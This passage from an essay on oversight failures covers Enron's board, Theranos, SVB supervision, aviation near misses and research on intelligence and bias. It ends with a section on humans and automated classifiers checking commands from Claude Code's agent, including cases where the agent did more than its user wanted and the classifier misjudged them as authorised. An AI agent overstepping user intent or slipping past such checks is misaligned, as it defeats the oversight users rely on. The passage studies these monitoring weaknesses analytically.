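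The directors were capable. The chairman of the audit committee had been an accounting professor and dean of Stanford's business school, and the investigators found that the board had considerable expertise in accounting and structured finance. Only one member of the audit committee seemed to have limited familiarity with complex accounting.

In February 1999 Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, gave the audit committee a one-page sheet that rated several of the company's accounting practices high risk. A lawyer for one of the Andersen partners present later wrote that the auditors also said some practices pushed the limits of what was acceptable. The committee's chairman did not recall hearing that. Andersen was facing prosecution by the time the lawyer wrote, so it had good reason to exaggerate its warnings, but the sheet dates from the meeting. No director objected or asked for a second opinion,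 and similar briefings followed once or twice a year until 2001.

In June 1999 the board let Enron's chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, set up and run a private fund, LJM1, that would do business with Enron. He would represent both parties in the same deals, which Enron's code of conduct prohibited. The board waived the rule during a one-hour telephone meeting that also dealt with a stock split, a new corporate jet and a power plant in the Middle East. It approved a second fund that October.

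An accounting specialist at Andersen had written beforehand that the idea was terrible, and wondered why any director "in his or her right mind" would approve it. The partner in charge of Enron's audit agreed, but instead of refusing to go along with the plan, he told Fastow that Andersen would require the chief executive and the board to approve it. This left it to the directors to stop the plan, but they were reassured by Andersen's involvement.

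The directors relied on somebody else for almost every other check as well.

| What needed checking | Who the directors thought was checking it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Enron's accounting | Andersen | Andersen approved the accounts each year while privately rating Enron a "maximum" risk |
| The document used to recruit investors for the second fund | Enron's law firm | The finance committee's chairman said the firm reported no problem. The document named two more Enron officers who had no permission to take part |
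| Whether deals with the funds were fair to Enron | Jeffrey Skilling, Enron's president, and two other officers | Skilling testified that he had no duty to review the deals. The others checked only procedure or risk |
| How much Fastow earned from the funds | Skilling at first, then the board's compensation committee | Nobody found out until October 2001 |

The last row fits the volunteer's dilemma less well, because in October 2000 the board gave somebody the job. Charles LeMaistre, who chaired the compensation committee, asked an Enron executive for the outside income of all senior officers. He did not name Fastow, to avoid starting gossip. He asked again, received nothing, and let the matter drop. A year later, after the Wall Street Journal had written about the funds, he and another director telephoned Fastow, who admitted receiving $45 million. Naming a responsible person evidently isn't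 enough if nobody sets a deadline or checks whether the person has finished.

Asking awkward questions would have strained relations on a board that the directors described as harmonious. They could recall only two occasions in many years when anyone had voted against a proposal. Diffused responsibility is only one explanation for their silence. A majority of the outside directors had financial ties to Enron beyond their board membership, through consulting fees, business deals or donations to institutions they worked for, so some may have been captured. Attention was also scarce. Committee meetings lasted an hour or two, and the audit committee spent 15 to 30 minutes on its first yearly review of the funds, looking at a single sheet that listed eight deals. The directors said that management had lied to them, which was partly true.

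All 13 Enron directors denied that the board had failed in its duties, and the five who testified at the hearing denied any responsibility for the collapse. Senator Joseph Lieberman listed the managers, Andersen, government watchdogs, stock analysts and rating agencies among those already blamed, in a statement on the hearing published as the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee's *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse*.

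### Eminent directors without votes

Theranos, founded by Elizabeth Holmes, claimed it could run a wide range of medical tests on a few drops of blood. Its technology never worked as advertised, and in 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors. The company's directors had included the former secretaries of state George Shultz and Henry Kissinger, a former secretary of defense, two former senators and a retired general.

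In his 2018 book *Bad Blood*, John Carreyrou, the journalist who exposed the company, writes that Shultz's grandson Tyler worked there and told Shultz in 2014 that the tests were unreliable. Shultz believed Holmes instead. He later testified that the board never voted, because Holmes would do whatever she decided anyway. Her shares gave her nearly all the voting power.

Theranos is a poor test of diffused responsibility, though it is often cited as proof that clever directors are no protection. Few of its directors knew anything about laboratory testing, so many may not have known how to check what Holmes told them. Any who did could not have outvoted her. In 2008, when the board had only four members and Holmes had less control, two executives told a director that her sales forecasts were unrealistic. The board decided to replace her as chief executive, but she talked them out of it in about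 two hours, which suggests that even a small board with the power to act can back down.

### When one director is busy elsewhere

A few natural experiments can show how much directors' attention matters at ordinary companies, which scandals cannot. Antonio Falato, Dalida Kadyrzhanova and Ugur Lel (2014) studied people who sat on more than one company's board. When a director or chief executive at one company died, the colleagues who had shared committee work with that person suddenly had more to do. Share prices fell at the other companies where these colleagues were directors, but not at companies that shared a director with the dead person's company if that director's workload had not increased.

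A death at another company doesn't change a director's intelligence, honesty or knowledge of the business, so this is good evidence that directors' time matters. It is weaker evidence of how much it matters, because share prices reflect investors' expectations, and investors may overreact.

Ronald Masulis and Emma Jincheng Zhang (2019) looked at a wider range of distractions, including illness and trouble at a director's main job. Distracted directors attended fewer meetings. Companies with more distracted directors lost value, made less profitable acquisitions and had lower-quality accounts. These effects were stronger when the distracted directors held important monitoring roles.

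These results also suggest that other directors don't fully make up for a distracted colleague, since the distraction would do little harm if they did. In the volunteer's dilemma, they would make up for it if they knew about the distraction. Perhaps they usually don't know, and keep relying on someone who has stopped reading the board papers. A chairman could ask at each meeting who had checked what, which would take almost no time.

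### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology companies and their investors. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as customers deposited money, and it put much of that money into long-term bonds. When interest rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value. Deposit insurance did not cover most of the deposits, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble.

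The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, supervised Silicon Valley Bank through its regional branch in San Francisco. After the bank failed in March 2023, Federal Reserve staff who had not supervised it investigated why. The *Executive Summary* of their review reports that the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks had.

| Date | What supervisors found or did |
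|---|---|
| 2020 and 2021 | Noted weaknesses in how the bank managed the risk of changing interest rates, but issued no formal finding |
| November 2021 | Issued six findings on liquidity, the bank's ability to pay depositors who want their money back |
| May 2022 | Found that the board, risk management and internal audit were all ineffective |
| August 2022 | Downgraded the bank for the first time since at least 2017 and planned an enforcement agreement |
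| November 2022 | Issued the first formal finding on interest-rate risk |
| December 1, 2022 | Told senior officials in a memo that clients had withdrawn a net $49 billion that year and that the bank's bonds had lost a lot of value |
| February 2023 | Named SVB in a briefing to the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors as a large bank with significant risks |
| March 9, 2023 | Depositors withdrew over $40 billion. California closed the bank the next day, with the enforcement agreement still in draft |

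The supervisors could have acted sooner. In the fall of 2021, Federal Reserve staff considered rating the bank's governance as deficient, but decided they did not have enough support for this because a previous team had rated the bank satisfactory only a few months earlier. Drafting the enforcement agreement then took more than seven months. Supervisors in San Francisco, supervisory staff in Washington, the Board's lawyers and California's state regulator all took part, and they waited to see whether upcoming examinations would give them more to include.

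The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* called this approach "too deliberative" and blamed an environment driven by consensus. The San Francisco branch had formal authority to change the bank's rating by itself, but it sought agreement from staff in Washington. Those staff also graded the branch's performance every year, so it had a reason to defer to them.

Here everyone had to agree, unlike in the volunteer's dilemma, where any one person can solve the problem. If four offices each independently have an 80 percent chance of approving a draft, all four approve it only 41 percent of the time. Each office may also feel safe asking for one more revision, because no single office is responsible for the delay.

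### Did the supervisors understand what they saw?

Supervisors of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) failed partly because they misunderstood its risks. Until August 2022, they rated its liquidity "strong", the highest rating available. One of the measures they commonly used counted the bank's large uninsured deposits as a stable source of money. The examiners who covered SVB before 2021 generally came from teams that dealt with smaller banks.

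Testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023) argued that the supervisors had been assertive enough, but about the wrong things. The 31 unresolved findings support this. About half concerned computer systems, data security or outside suppliers, six concerned liquidity, and only one concerned interest-rate risk. So before 2022, a more perceptive examiner might have made a real difference, as might an ordinary one with experience of large banks.

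By December 2022 the supervisors had described the danger in writing but had not yet acted on it. Prompt action then might not have saved the bank, which had already bought the bonds. An enforcement agreement would have required better management, which takes time to have any effect. Earlier action would have had a better chance, but the supervisors were slowest to reach consensus in 2021, when it could have done the most good.

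The Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) acknowledges that the staff wrote their review of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) with hindsight and in less than seven weeks. The staff also blamed a shift in policy after 2018, when supervisors came to feel they needed more evidence before criticizing a bank. Hours spent supervising SVB fell by more than 40 percent between 2017 and 2020, partly because of the pandemic, while the bank was growing quickly.

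A new review disputes the part about policy. It blames a culture of risk aversion and diffuse decision-making among supervisory staff, not deregulation, according to Law360's *Fed 'Risk Aversion' Contributed To SVB's Failure, Report Says*. Michelle Bowman, now the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, announced the review's initial findings in September in Bowman (2026), *Speech by Vice Chair for Supervision Bowman on initial findings*. In October she said that supervisors had known of the bank's major vulnerabilities at least nine months before it failed, according to EconoTimes' *Fed supervisors knew SVB risks nine months before failure, Bowman says*.

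Senators had already questioned the independence of the consulting firm that conducted the review. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), they noted the firm's apparent ties to Randal Quarles, who designed the 2019 deregulation that Bowman had voted for. The initial findings also reassess three earlier government reviews (Campbell, 2026, *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*), so they add little independent evidence. Still, the two reviews come from opposite sides of the argument over deregulation, and both conclude that the supervisors knew about serious problems and were slow to act.

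One remedy is to make action automatic. Banking law already requires regulators to step in when a bank's capital falls too low, but SVB's reported capital looked healthy. In 2011 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that regulators consider adding triggers based on other measures, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2023). A trigger also needs a deadline. Under Federal Reserve rules, the downgrade of August 2022 created a presumption that an enforcement agreement would follow, but the bank failed while the agreement was still being drafted.

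### The New York Fed had already heard this

In 2009 the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its bank supervisors had not done more before the financial crisis. Beim interviewed staff there and found that many were afraid to contradict their superiors, and that the search for consensus tended to water down their concerns. One told him that nobody felt individually accountable for the mistakes of the crisis, because decisions were made by consensus. Others described undue deference to the banks, which is closer to regulatory capture than to fear of superiors.

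Beim's evidence consists of what employees said after a disaster, when it was convenient to say that everyone had been responsible. His recommendations that the bank encourage dissent and hire people who would speak up were easy enough to follow. Fourteen years later, the Federal Reserve's staff made similar criticisms of how a different regional branch had supervised SVB, so either that branch had not learned the lesson or fear and consensus are hard to remove through recommendations.

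### Near misses over Washington

On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. Six weeks later, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, reported that the warning signs were already in the government's data. On 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024, a commercial airplane and a helicopter near the airport had come within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. On 85 of these, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically.

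The FAA could have counted the near misses at any time, and doing so takes no unusual intelligence. Some of its staff knew about the danger without the count. A working group that included controllers had proposed marking hot spots on the helicopter charts, but the agency rejected the idea. In January 2026 the NTSB found that the probable cause of the accident included the FAA's failure to review its helicopter routes and the available data, and its failure to act on recommendations.

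Controllers could let pilots keep clear of each other by eye, which made individual pilots responsible for each encounter, but no pilot could see that there had been thousands. The pattern was less obvious at the time than it looks in hindsight, because the FAA collects a vast amount of data and most close encounters end safely. Still, any routine search for airplanes and helicopters flying too near each other would have found the 85 closest encounters, so hindsight is less of a problem here than usual.

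### When more checkers help

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many people wanted more guards at nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in 2004 that extra guards could make the sites less secure. Guards may watch less carefully when they rely on each other, a problem called diffused responsibility. Managers who feel safer may take more risks. Each new guard might also help thieves. If one corrupt guard is enough for a theft and each guard has a 1 percent chance of being corrupt, a team of ten has nearly a 10 percent chance of including a corrupt guard.

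Sagan shows that more checkers can do harm, but not that they usually do. Lucija Muehlenbachs, Stefan Staubli and Mark Cohen (2016) found that larger teams of inspectors imposed stricter sanctions on offshore oil and gas platforms in the Gulf of Mexico. If diffused responsibility were the main influence on these inspectors, larger teams should have been more lenient.

The inspectors travel to the platform together and can see whether a colleague is doing any work, whereas the players in Diekmann's game don't know what the others have done. This difference probably matters. Inspectors may also find it less unpleasant to order a platform to stop production when two colleagues are with them. *The Volunteer’s Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025) analyzes a version of the game in which the burden of volunteering falls steeply as more people volunteer. If the burden is low enough to begin with,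 larger groups can then become more likely to act. Three inspectors are also harder to bribe or befriend than one, which may explain part of the extra strictness.

Enron's directors, by contrast, rarely spoke to each other or to the auditors between meetings, and each could assume that someone else had looked. If two of them had reviewed the full paperwork for the eight deals with the auditor, that would have been closer to an offshore inspection than adding a sixteenth director to the board.

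## Whether intelligence protects against bias, inattention and collusion

Gujarat's auditors knew how to measure pollution, and food inspectors are as intelligent in mid-afternoon as they are in the morning. Supporters of enhancement could answer that more intelligent people might also be more honest, pay closer attention and notice their own mistakes sooner. If so, raising intelligence would improve every step of oversight.

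Intelligence would make a big difference if it reduced failures at every step. In the imaginary distracted office, perfect understanding alone raised the chance of stopping a problem from 7.2 to 9 percent. Suppose instead that smarter staff failed a fifth less often at each step, so that attention rose from 0.3 to 0.44, understanding from 0.8 to 0.84, reporting from 0.5 to 0.6 and action from 0.6 to 0.68. The chance would then be about 15 percent, more than double the original 7.2 percent.

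### What counts as intelligence?

Yudkowsky and Soares think scientists often cling to refuted theories until they die because humans aren't savvy, careful and self-aware enough, not because of a law of nature. They think a sufficiently enhanced person might still make plenty of mistakes without being systematically overconfident, even in an unfamiliar subject. They claim less about honesty. They expect enhanced people to have much the same emotions and motives as everyone else, which is reassuring compared with an AI, but ordinary human motives didn't keep Gujarat's auditors honest.

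Benson-Tilsen argues in *HIA and X-risk part 1* that self-deception is a matter of degree. People can easily persuade themselves not to worry about something abstract that may happen in 20 years, but they rarely jump off a roof believing they can fly. Understanding can make an abstract danger feel concrete. Someone who knows how viruses spread will recoil from a needle that has just been in the arm of a person with HIV, even though the virus is invisible. Benson-Tilsen thinks smarter AI researchers would similarly come to see what they are building as dangerous. He accepts that very smart people can still talk themselves into false beliefs.

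*HIA and X-risk part 2*, however, argues that alignment research also takes patience, wisdom, humility about one's own reasoning, and a habit of asking how a system could fail, and that these are less tied to IQ than technical problem-solving is. It adds that extremely smart people might become so impressed with themselves that they stop taking advice. It compares raising IQ alone to giving a three-year-old an adult's strength without an adult's self-control.

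Much of this dispute depends on what "intelligence" means. Benson-Tilsen defines it broadly, as the ability to solve any problem limited by thinking, but he says in practice it means IQ, because IQ is fairly easy to measure. The table compares the two meanings, and its first column of answers follows his lists, while the second is a rough judgment.

| Trait | Part of intelligence in the wide sense? | Does an IQ test measure it? |
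|---|---|---|
| Solving hard reasoning problems | Yes | Yes |
| Attending to something steadily | Yes | Partly |
| Good judgment and wisdom | Yes | Hardly |
| Performing well under stress | Yes | Hardly |
| Conscientiousness and determination | No | No |
| Kindness | No | No |

Intelligence in the wide sense includes steady attention, so it protects against inattention by definition. But embryo selection and gene editing would have to rely on genetic scores for IQ, so the claim has to hold for IQ as well. Benson-Tilsen argues that judgment and wisdom are themselves hard mental tasks. This makes it plausible that IQ helps with them, but doesn't show how much, and neither of his lists includes honesty.

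### Do clever people see their own biases?

Most people think they are less biased than others, which psychologists call the bias blind spot. In 2012 Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich compared people's blind spots with several measures of ability and thinking style, including self-reported scores on the SAT, a US college entrance test. In the first of their two studies, 482 students read descriptions of common biases and rated how strongly they and the average student showed each one. More able students had larger blind spots. But they generally did no better than the others on tests of actual bias, so they had little reason to think they were less biased than average.

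Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, repeated the comparison with a test of ability instead of self-reported scores. In two experiments, with 653 and 404 North American adults, they found the same weak correlation of 0.20 between ability and the blind spot. Of two people picked at random, the one with the higher test score would have the larger blind spot about 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. An earlier study of social biases had found no such relationship with verbal SAT scores and a slightly negative one with math scores.

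The correlation also comes from a different source in each experiment. In the first, more able people rated themselves as less biased. In the second, more and less able people rated themselves about the same, but the more able rated others as more biased.

In the second experiment, Mandel and colleagues also tested whether people showed six of the biases:

| Bias | What it means | Weaker in more able people? |
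|---|---|---|
| Belief bias | Accepting a bad argument because its conclusion is believable | Yes |
| Outcome bias | Judging a decision by how it turned out | Yes |
| Anchoring | Letting an irrelevant number pull an estimate toward it | Yes |
| Conjunction fallacy | Thinking two things together are likelier than one of them alone | No clear effect |
| Halo effect | Letting one good impression of a person color the rest | No clear effect |
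| Self-serving bias | Taking credit for success and blaming failure on circumstances | No clear effect |

So more able people may have been partly right to think themselves less biased. But they were no better at avoiding the halo effect and self-serving bias, the two biases that matter most for capture. A regulator who trusts Madoff's trading story because Madoff once chaired Nasdaq shows a halo effect, and an auditor who explains away a client's bad figures may be showing something like self-serving bias. The experiment used only one short task for each bias, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit from higher ability.

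The blind spot may not be a mistake. The questionnaires state that people show each bias, so anyone who believes the questionnaire will rate the average person as biased. About three quarters of participants did so in each experiment. Mandel and colleagues found more support for this explanation than for the two others they tested. So these studies don't show that intelligence blinds people to their own faults, but they give no sign that it helps people see them.

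### Figures people would rather not believe

Overseers often have to read data that would be inconvenient if true. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2013), in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, tested how people do this, using a sample of 1,111 American adults. Some participants saw the results of an imaginary trial of a skin cream:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
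| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

Only 75 percent of the people who used the cream got better, compared with 84 percent of those who didn't. The cream seems to work at first glance because 223 is by far the largest number. Other participants saw the same numbers presented as the effect of a gun-control law on crime. The experimenters also swapped the column headings for some people, so that the right answer pleased liberals in some cases and conservatives in others.

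People who were good with numbers did better on the skin cream problem. On the gun control problem, people were more likely to find the right answer when it suited their politics, by about 45 percentage points among the highly numerate and 25 points among the least numerate. Kahan and colleagues concluded that numerate people use their skill selectively, to protect what they already believe.

Later studies mostly confirm that people misread figures they dislike, but not that numerate people do so more. Ballarini and Sloman report this pattern in *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”*. A guest post on the website of Kahan's own research group, the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2017), asked whether their study was a convincing replication. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, in *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning in a Western European Sample*, asked 746 people about immigration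 instead of guns and also found motivated reasoning, but no greater polarization among the most numerate. *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), a large study with its analysis fixed in advance, did not reproduce the original finding.

Even if the original finding were solid, it would not show that numerate people are more biased. Suppose the first impression is misleading, and everyone accepts it when it is welcome and checks it only when it is unwelcome. When they check, less numerate people find the right answer 20 percent of the time and more numerate people 80 percent. When they don't check, neither group finds it. Accuracy therefore differs between welcome and unwelcome impressions by 20 points for the less numerate group and 80 points for the more numerate group, although both are equally biased. The more numerate group is also right more often overall.

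An auditor like this would be excellent at finding errors in accounts that looked suspicious, but would miss them when a client's healthy profits were welcome news. Greater ability would help only with accounts the auditor wanted to check. A supervisor could help the same auditor find more errors by also requiring checks of a few welcome results.

### Lapses of attention

The evidence that intelligence helps with attention is better. In a common test, a row of zeros appears on a screen for one to ten seconds and then starts counting up. The person has to press a key as soon as the count starts, and does this about 75 times in ten minutes. Everyone responds quickly most of the time, but now and then a person's mind wanders and they respond very slowly.

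Unsworth, Redick and colleagues (2010), in *Lapses in sustained attention and their relation to executive control*, found that people's slowest responses, but not their fastest, were related to their fluid intelligence (their ability to solve unfamiliar problems). This suggests that less intelligent people have more lapses of attention, not just slower reactions. Unsworth (2015), in *Consistency of attentional control as an important cognitive trait*, found a similar link with fluid intelligence among 181 students. In a second experiment, people with inconsistent attention in the laboratory also reported more failures of attention in everyday life.

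The best estimate of the effect's size uses working memory capacity, the ability to hold information in mind while doing something else, which is closely related to intelligence but not the same. In *Working Memory Capacity and Sustained Attention*, Unsworth and Robison pooled data from 1,551 people and found a correlation of −0.20 between this capacity and response times in the slowest fifth of a person's responses. This relationship is as weak as the one between ability and the bias blind spot.

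*Do Attentional Lapses Account for the Worst Performance Rule?* (Löffler, Frischkorn and colleagues, 2021) cites a meta-analysis of 3,767 people confirming that slow responses predict intelligence better than fast ones do. In their own study of 85 people, the researchers measured lapses in attention with questionnaires, brain recordings and repeated questions about whether people were thinking about the task. Together these measures accounted for this pattern, but most had small effects individually.

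Lapses are different from the decline that Mackworth saw over a two-hour watch. Unsworth and Robison found only weak and inconsistent evidence that people with more working memory decline less over time. However, *Faster, Smarter, and More Attentive* (Tsukahara, Mashburn and colleagues, 2025) found that people who were better at controlling their attention declined less. So a more intelligent inspector will probably have fewer lapses, but may or may not decline less over time.

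Better working conditions can remove some of the advantage of intelligence. When Unsworth and Robison fixed the wait before each signal at two seconds, lapses became rare and working memory no longer predicted performance. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* reports that giving people feedback at intervals improved their vigilance, particularly if their fluid intelligence was relatively low. An employer who can give feedback therefore has less to gain from hiring or creating more intelligent staff, at least for this kind of work. But real faults don't arrive at such short, regular intervals, and employers can't give feedback about faults that nobody has found.

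### Honesty when nobody is looking

Bradley Ruffle and Yossef Tobol (2017) asked 427 Israeli soldiers to roll a die in private and report the number. For each point reported, a soldier could leave half an hour earlier at the end of the week, and nobody could tell whether a particular soldier had lied. Soldiers with higher scores on the army's entrance assessment gave more honest reports on average. Ruffle and Tobol found the same pattern among 156 civilians who rolled the die for cash.

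This supports the case for enhancement, but the soldiers with higher scores may have had more comfortable postings and so less need to leave early. They may also have been quicker to suspect that somebody would notice too many sixes. A meta-analysis by Delroy Paulhus and Patrick Dubois (2015) found that less able students are more likely to cheat, but they also have more to gain from copying an answer.

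The stakes were also small, and ordinary people are fairly honest in such experiments. Johannes Abeler, Daniele Nosenzo and Collin Raymond (2019) combined 90 studies with more than 44,000 participants and found that people gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. Gujarat's auditors were much less honest when they could lose a client by telling the truth, and there was only weak evidence that Swedish audit partners with higher IQs did more to restrain inflated accounts. Intelligence may make people somewhat more honest when little is at stake, but nobody seems to have tested whether it still does so when honesty threatens their income.

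### Better at cooperating, including in fraud

Because no court will enforce a bribe, a factory that has received a clean report could refuse to pay the auditor, and an auditor who has taken the money could report the factory anyway. They can trust each other only if each expects to gain more from future deals than from cheating on this one.

Economists study this problem with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos (2019) had people play a version in which two partners each earned 48 points per round if both cooperated and 25 if neither did. If only one cooperated, the cheat earned 50 and the other 12. After each round, there was a 75 percent chance of another with the same partner, so players could expect three more rounds on average. A player who cheated a cooperative partner therefore gained 2 points in that round but, if the partner then stopped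 cooperating for good, lost 23 points in each later round, or 69 on average.

The economists gave everyone an intelligence test and put the higher and lower scorers in separate groups. In an early version of the research, both groups began by cooperating about equally often. Cooperation then rose to almost 100 percent among the higher scorers and fell among the lower scorers. Small differences in how consistently people responded to a partner's cooperation added up over many rounds. Conscientiousness and agreeableness had only temporary effects.

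This could improve oversight, since two offices that share evidence, or examiners who take turns doing the tedious parts of an inspection, are each tempted to leave the work to the other. But the auditor and the factory are playing this game too, and the same patience and consistency would help them keep a corrupt arrangement going. Which effect is larger probably depends on whom the overseer deals with repeatedly. Under Gujarat's old rules, an auditor who pleased a plant could expect to work for it again, and the regulator rarely checked anything, so more intelligent auditors might have colluded even more reliably.

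The experiment also suggests a way to reduce collusion. When Proto and colleagues lowered the chance of another round, intelligence no longer affected cooperation. Moving inspectors among sites similarly shortens their relationship with each firm, so it should remove much of a clever inspector's advantage in collusion. Keeping the inspectors' own teams together would preserve the benefits of intelligence for useful cooperation among colleagues.

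Nobody outside the game lost anything when the players cooperated, but collusion between an auditor and a factory harms the people who breathe the air. Some people who would cooperate in a laboratory would refuse to collude. Enhanced overseers would also deal mainly with ordinary people. In a later study, the same economists found that high scorers punished cheating more harshly in mixed groups than among themselves, and earned less.

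### Would better reasoning make people better?

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued in 2008 that enhancing intelligence is dangerous unless people also become more moral. In their view, it is easier to harm people than to help them, and science keeps making it easier for a small group to kill a great many people. Smarter people would speed up science further, and a few would misuse their new abilities even if nearly everyone else used them well.

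If one person in a million wanted to cause mass death, there would be 8,000 such people worldwide. If one in 10,000 of them were able to, there would be about a 55 percent chance that at least one person was both willing and able. If enhancement made one in 1,000 of them able to, there would probably be about eight. Persson and Savulescu thought that biological methods of making people more moral were probably a long way off, so they saw a reason against cognitive enhancement for the foreseeable future. They granted that there were also reasons for it and did not try to decide which were stronger.

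In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, Benson-Tilsen draws the opposite conclusion from the same premise. He argues that good outcomes need more ideas because they are harder to achieve than bad ones, so extra intelligence should do more to bring them about. His argument works for disasters that people can already cause without much intelligence, since extra intelligence then mostly helps those trying to prevent them. The opposing argument works when a disaster is just beyond the reach of those who want it, because a small increase in their ability could be catastrophic.

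The philosopher John Harris replied to Persson and Savulescu in 2011 that better reasoning is the main route to better conduct. He argued that much wrongdoing depends on false beliefs, which education and clear thinking can correct. Racists, for example, usually believe false things about the people they hate. Harris was also wary of using drugs or genetic modification to change people's feelings, because the same dispositions can lead to good or bad conduct. A treatment that removed aggression might stop someone from defending a victim. Persson and Savulescu answered that people often know what is right and fail to do it.

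Both descriptions fit real overseers. The bankers who bought houses in 2005 held a false belief that better reasoning might have corrected. The Boeing employees knew about the ten-second test but kept quiet. New rules made Gujarat's auditors far more honest without either kind of enhancement. For ordinary overseers, changing incentives is a more practical way to improve conduct than waiting for a moral drug. This doesn't refute Persson and Savulescu, who mainly worry about people who want to commit mass murder.

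### Far above the normal range

Participants in these studies were mostly students, soldiers and volunteers, and few can have had an IQ much above 150, far below Benson-Tilsen's goal of 205. The simplest way to guess what people at 205 would be like is to extend the straight line that fits everyone else.

If IQ correlates with lapses of attention as strongly as working memory does, 0.20 in size, then someone at Benson-Tilsen's goal of seven standard deviations above average in IQ would be 1.4 standard deviations better than average at avoiding lapses. About one ordinary person in 12 is already that good. An agency that wanted steadier inspectors could test applicants' attention and hire the best twelfth, without waiting decades for enhanced children to grow up. The real correlation is probably stronger than the measured one, because tests are imperfect. If it were 0.40, only about one person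 in 400 would be as good as the enhanced person, but an agency could still recruit such people.

The straight line may not continue that far. Benson-Tilsen himself writes in *HIA and X-risk part 2* that nobody understands the tails of cognitive performance. There is some evidence that ability keeps helping well above the average. David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow studied 13-year-olds who scored in the top 1 percent, and the highest scorers among them went on to earn more doctorates and patents, according to a National Academies report. But inventing things tests reasoning, so these results provide little evidence about honesty or self-knowledge. Some benefits must also level off, since a group that already cooperates almost every time can hardly cooperate more.

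Tsukahara and colleagues think intelligence and attention go together because good control of attention makes people both quicker and better at reasoning. If so, genetic variants that raise IQ by improving attention would make an overseer both more intelligent and more attentive, while variants that raise IQ in some other way might leave attention unchanged. We can't tell from a correlation among ordinary people which kind of variant an embryo-selection program would mostly pick.

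Yudkowsky and Soares could reasonably say that none of this applies to people smarter than von Neumann, who might cross some threshold of self-awareness that students never approach. If so, studies of ordinary people can't support their prediction either. They want enhancement to proceed slowly, which would leave time to test the prediction. Researchers could ask the first enhanced adults to make hundreds of forecasts and say how sure they were of each, then compare their confidence with how often they were right.

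## What limits the people who check AI output

Ordinary users do much of the checking of AI today. With Claude Code, a tool from the AI company Anthropic, a programmer describes a job and an AI agent does it by editing files and running commands on the programmer's computer. Until August 2026, the tool asked permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file.

Most of the oversight chain works almost perfectly here, because the programmer can see the command on the screen and stop it at once by refusing, without reporting to anyone. Oversight can still fail if the programmer doesn't pay attention, doesn't understand the command, or doesn't care enough to refuse it.

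### One dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on how well people use this power. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

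Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused. Anthropic also tested auto mode on the same commands. In auto mode, a separate AI model checks each command and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed at outside systems. It blocked 937, or 89 percent. The other figures in the table were calculated by subtraction from the ones Anthropic published.

| | Automated check blocked the command | Automated check allowed it | Total |
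|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that the automated check missed, so having a person review commands after the check would have added very little. People did better on the commands it blocked, refusing about 15 percent of them, so some commands were probably harder for both people and the check to catch.

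In an earlier test described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the check blocked only 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's own staff, so it doesn't succeed by refusing everything. It missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which Claude had done more than its user wanted, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. Some of the 52 cases were collected because an employee had refused the action, so people do catch some of these. Anthropic wrote that switching to the automated check is arguably a step backward for a person who reviews every action carefully.

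### Tired, baffled or indifferent?

The testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more prompts. This looks like the decline that Mackworth found among people watching a clock, although the testers who got that far may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

Fatigue explains only a small part of the failure, though. Even early in a session, testers approved 83 percent of the dangerous commands. If they had stayed as alert as they were at the start, the overall refusal rate would have risen from 13.6 to 17 percent.

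Programmers who have approved thousands of harmless commands at work may already be inattentive when a session starts. But the testers may instead have read the command and not understood it. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because nobody showed the testers the same commands one at a time and asked whether they were dangerous.

If every tester who recognized a dangerous command refused it, then the share who refused, 0.136, equals the share who read the prompt properly multiplied by the share of those readers who recognized the danger. If 90 percent of readers would have recognized it, only 15 percent of testers were reading properly, and if 30 percent would have, 45 percent were. Attention was the weaker step if more than 37 percent of careful readers (the square root of 0.136) would have recognized the danger. That seems likely for professional testers and clearly dangerous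 commands, but "clearly dangerous" is Anthropic's description, and a professional tester may not know much about shell commands.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), which studied a different task, suggests that people recognize danger fairly well when asked to look for it. People recruited online judged written plans for AI-controlled robots. Panels of three, voting without help, correctly identified 89.7 percent of the detailed plans that were unsafe. Their job was easier than that of Anthropic's testers because judging safety was their only task.

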